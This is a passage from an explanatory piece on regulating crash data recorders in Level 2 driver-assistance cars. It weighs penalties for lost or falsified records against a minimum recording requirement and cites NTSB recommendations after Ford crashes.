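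The most serious objection to penalties is that they could encourage companies to record less. A company that never makes a log can't be penalised for losing or falsifying it, and one that doesn't monitor its cars for crashes will have fewer to report. NHTSA delayed longer EDR recordings partly because of a similar risk, that manufacturers might disable their recorders. Companies do need data to improve their software, but Ford's monitoring programmes show that a company can collect data for its own purposes without collecting what a crash investigator needs.

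Under section 30170 of federal law, a person who corrects a false report within a reasonable time can avoid the 15-year penalty, unless they knew that the violation would lead to a death or serious injury. This encourages companies to be honest about the records they have, but it does not address missing records.

A minimum recording requirement addresses the problem more directly. In its March 2026 report on the two Ford crashes, the NTSB closed its three data recommendations from the Williston crash and classified the government's response to each as unacceptable. It now wants every new Level 2 car to record whether the automation was available, was on, or would not switch on, along with any driver alerts and system faults. Combined with automatic crash notification, this would stop manufacturers from avoiding scrutiny by leaving out the recorder or not looking for crashes. It would not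 require a record of what the software detected, so a company could still choose not to keep the evidence that mattered most in the Tempe crash.
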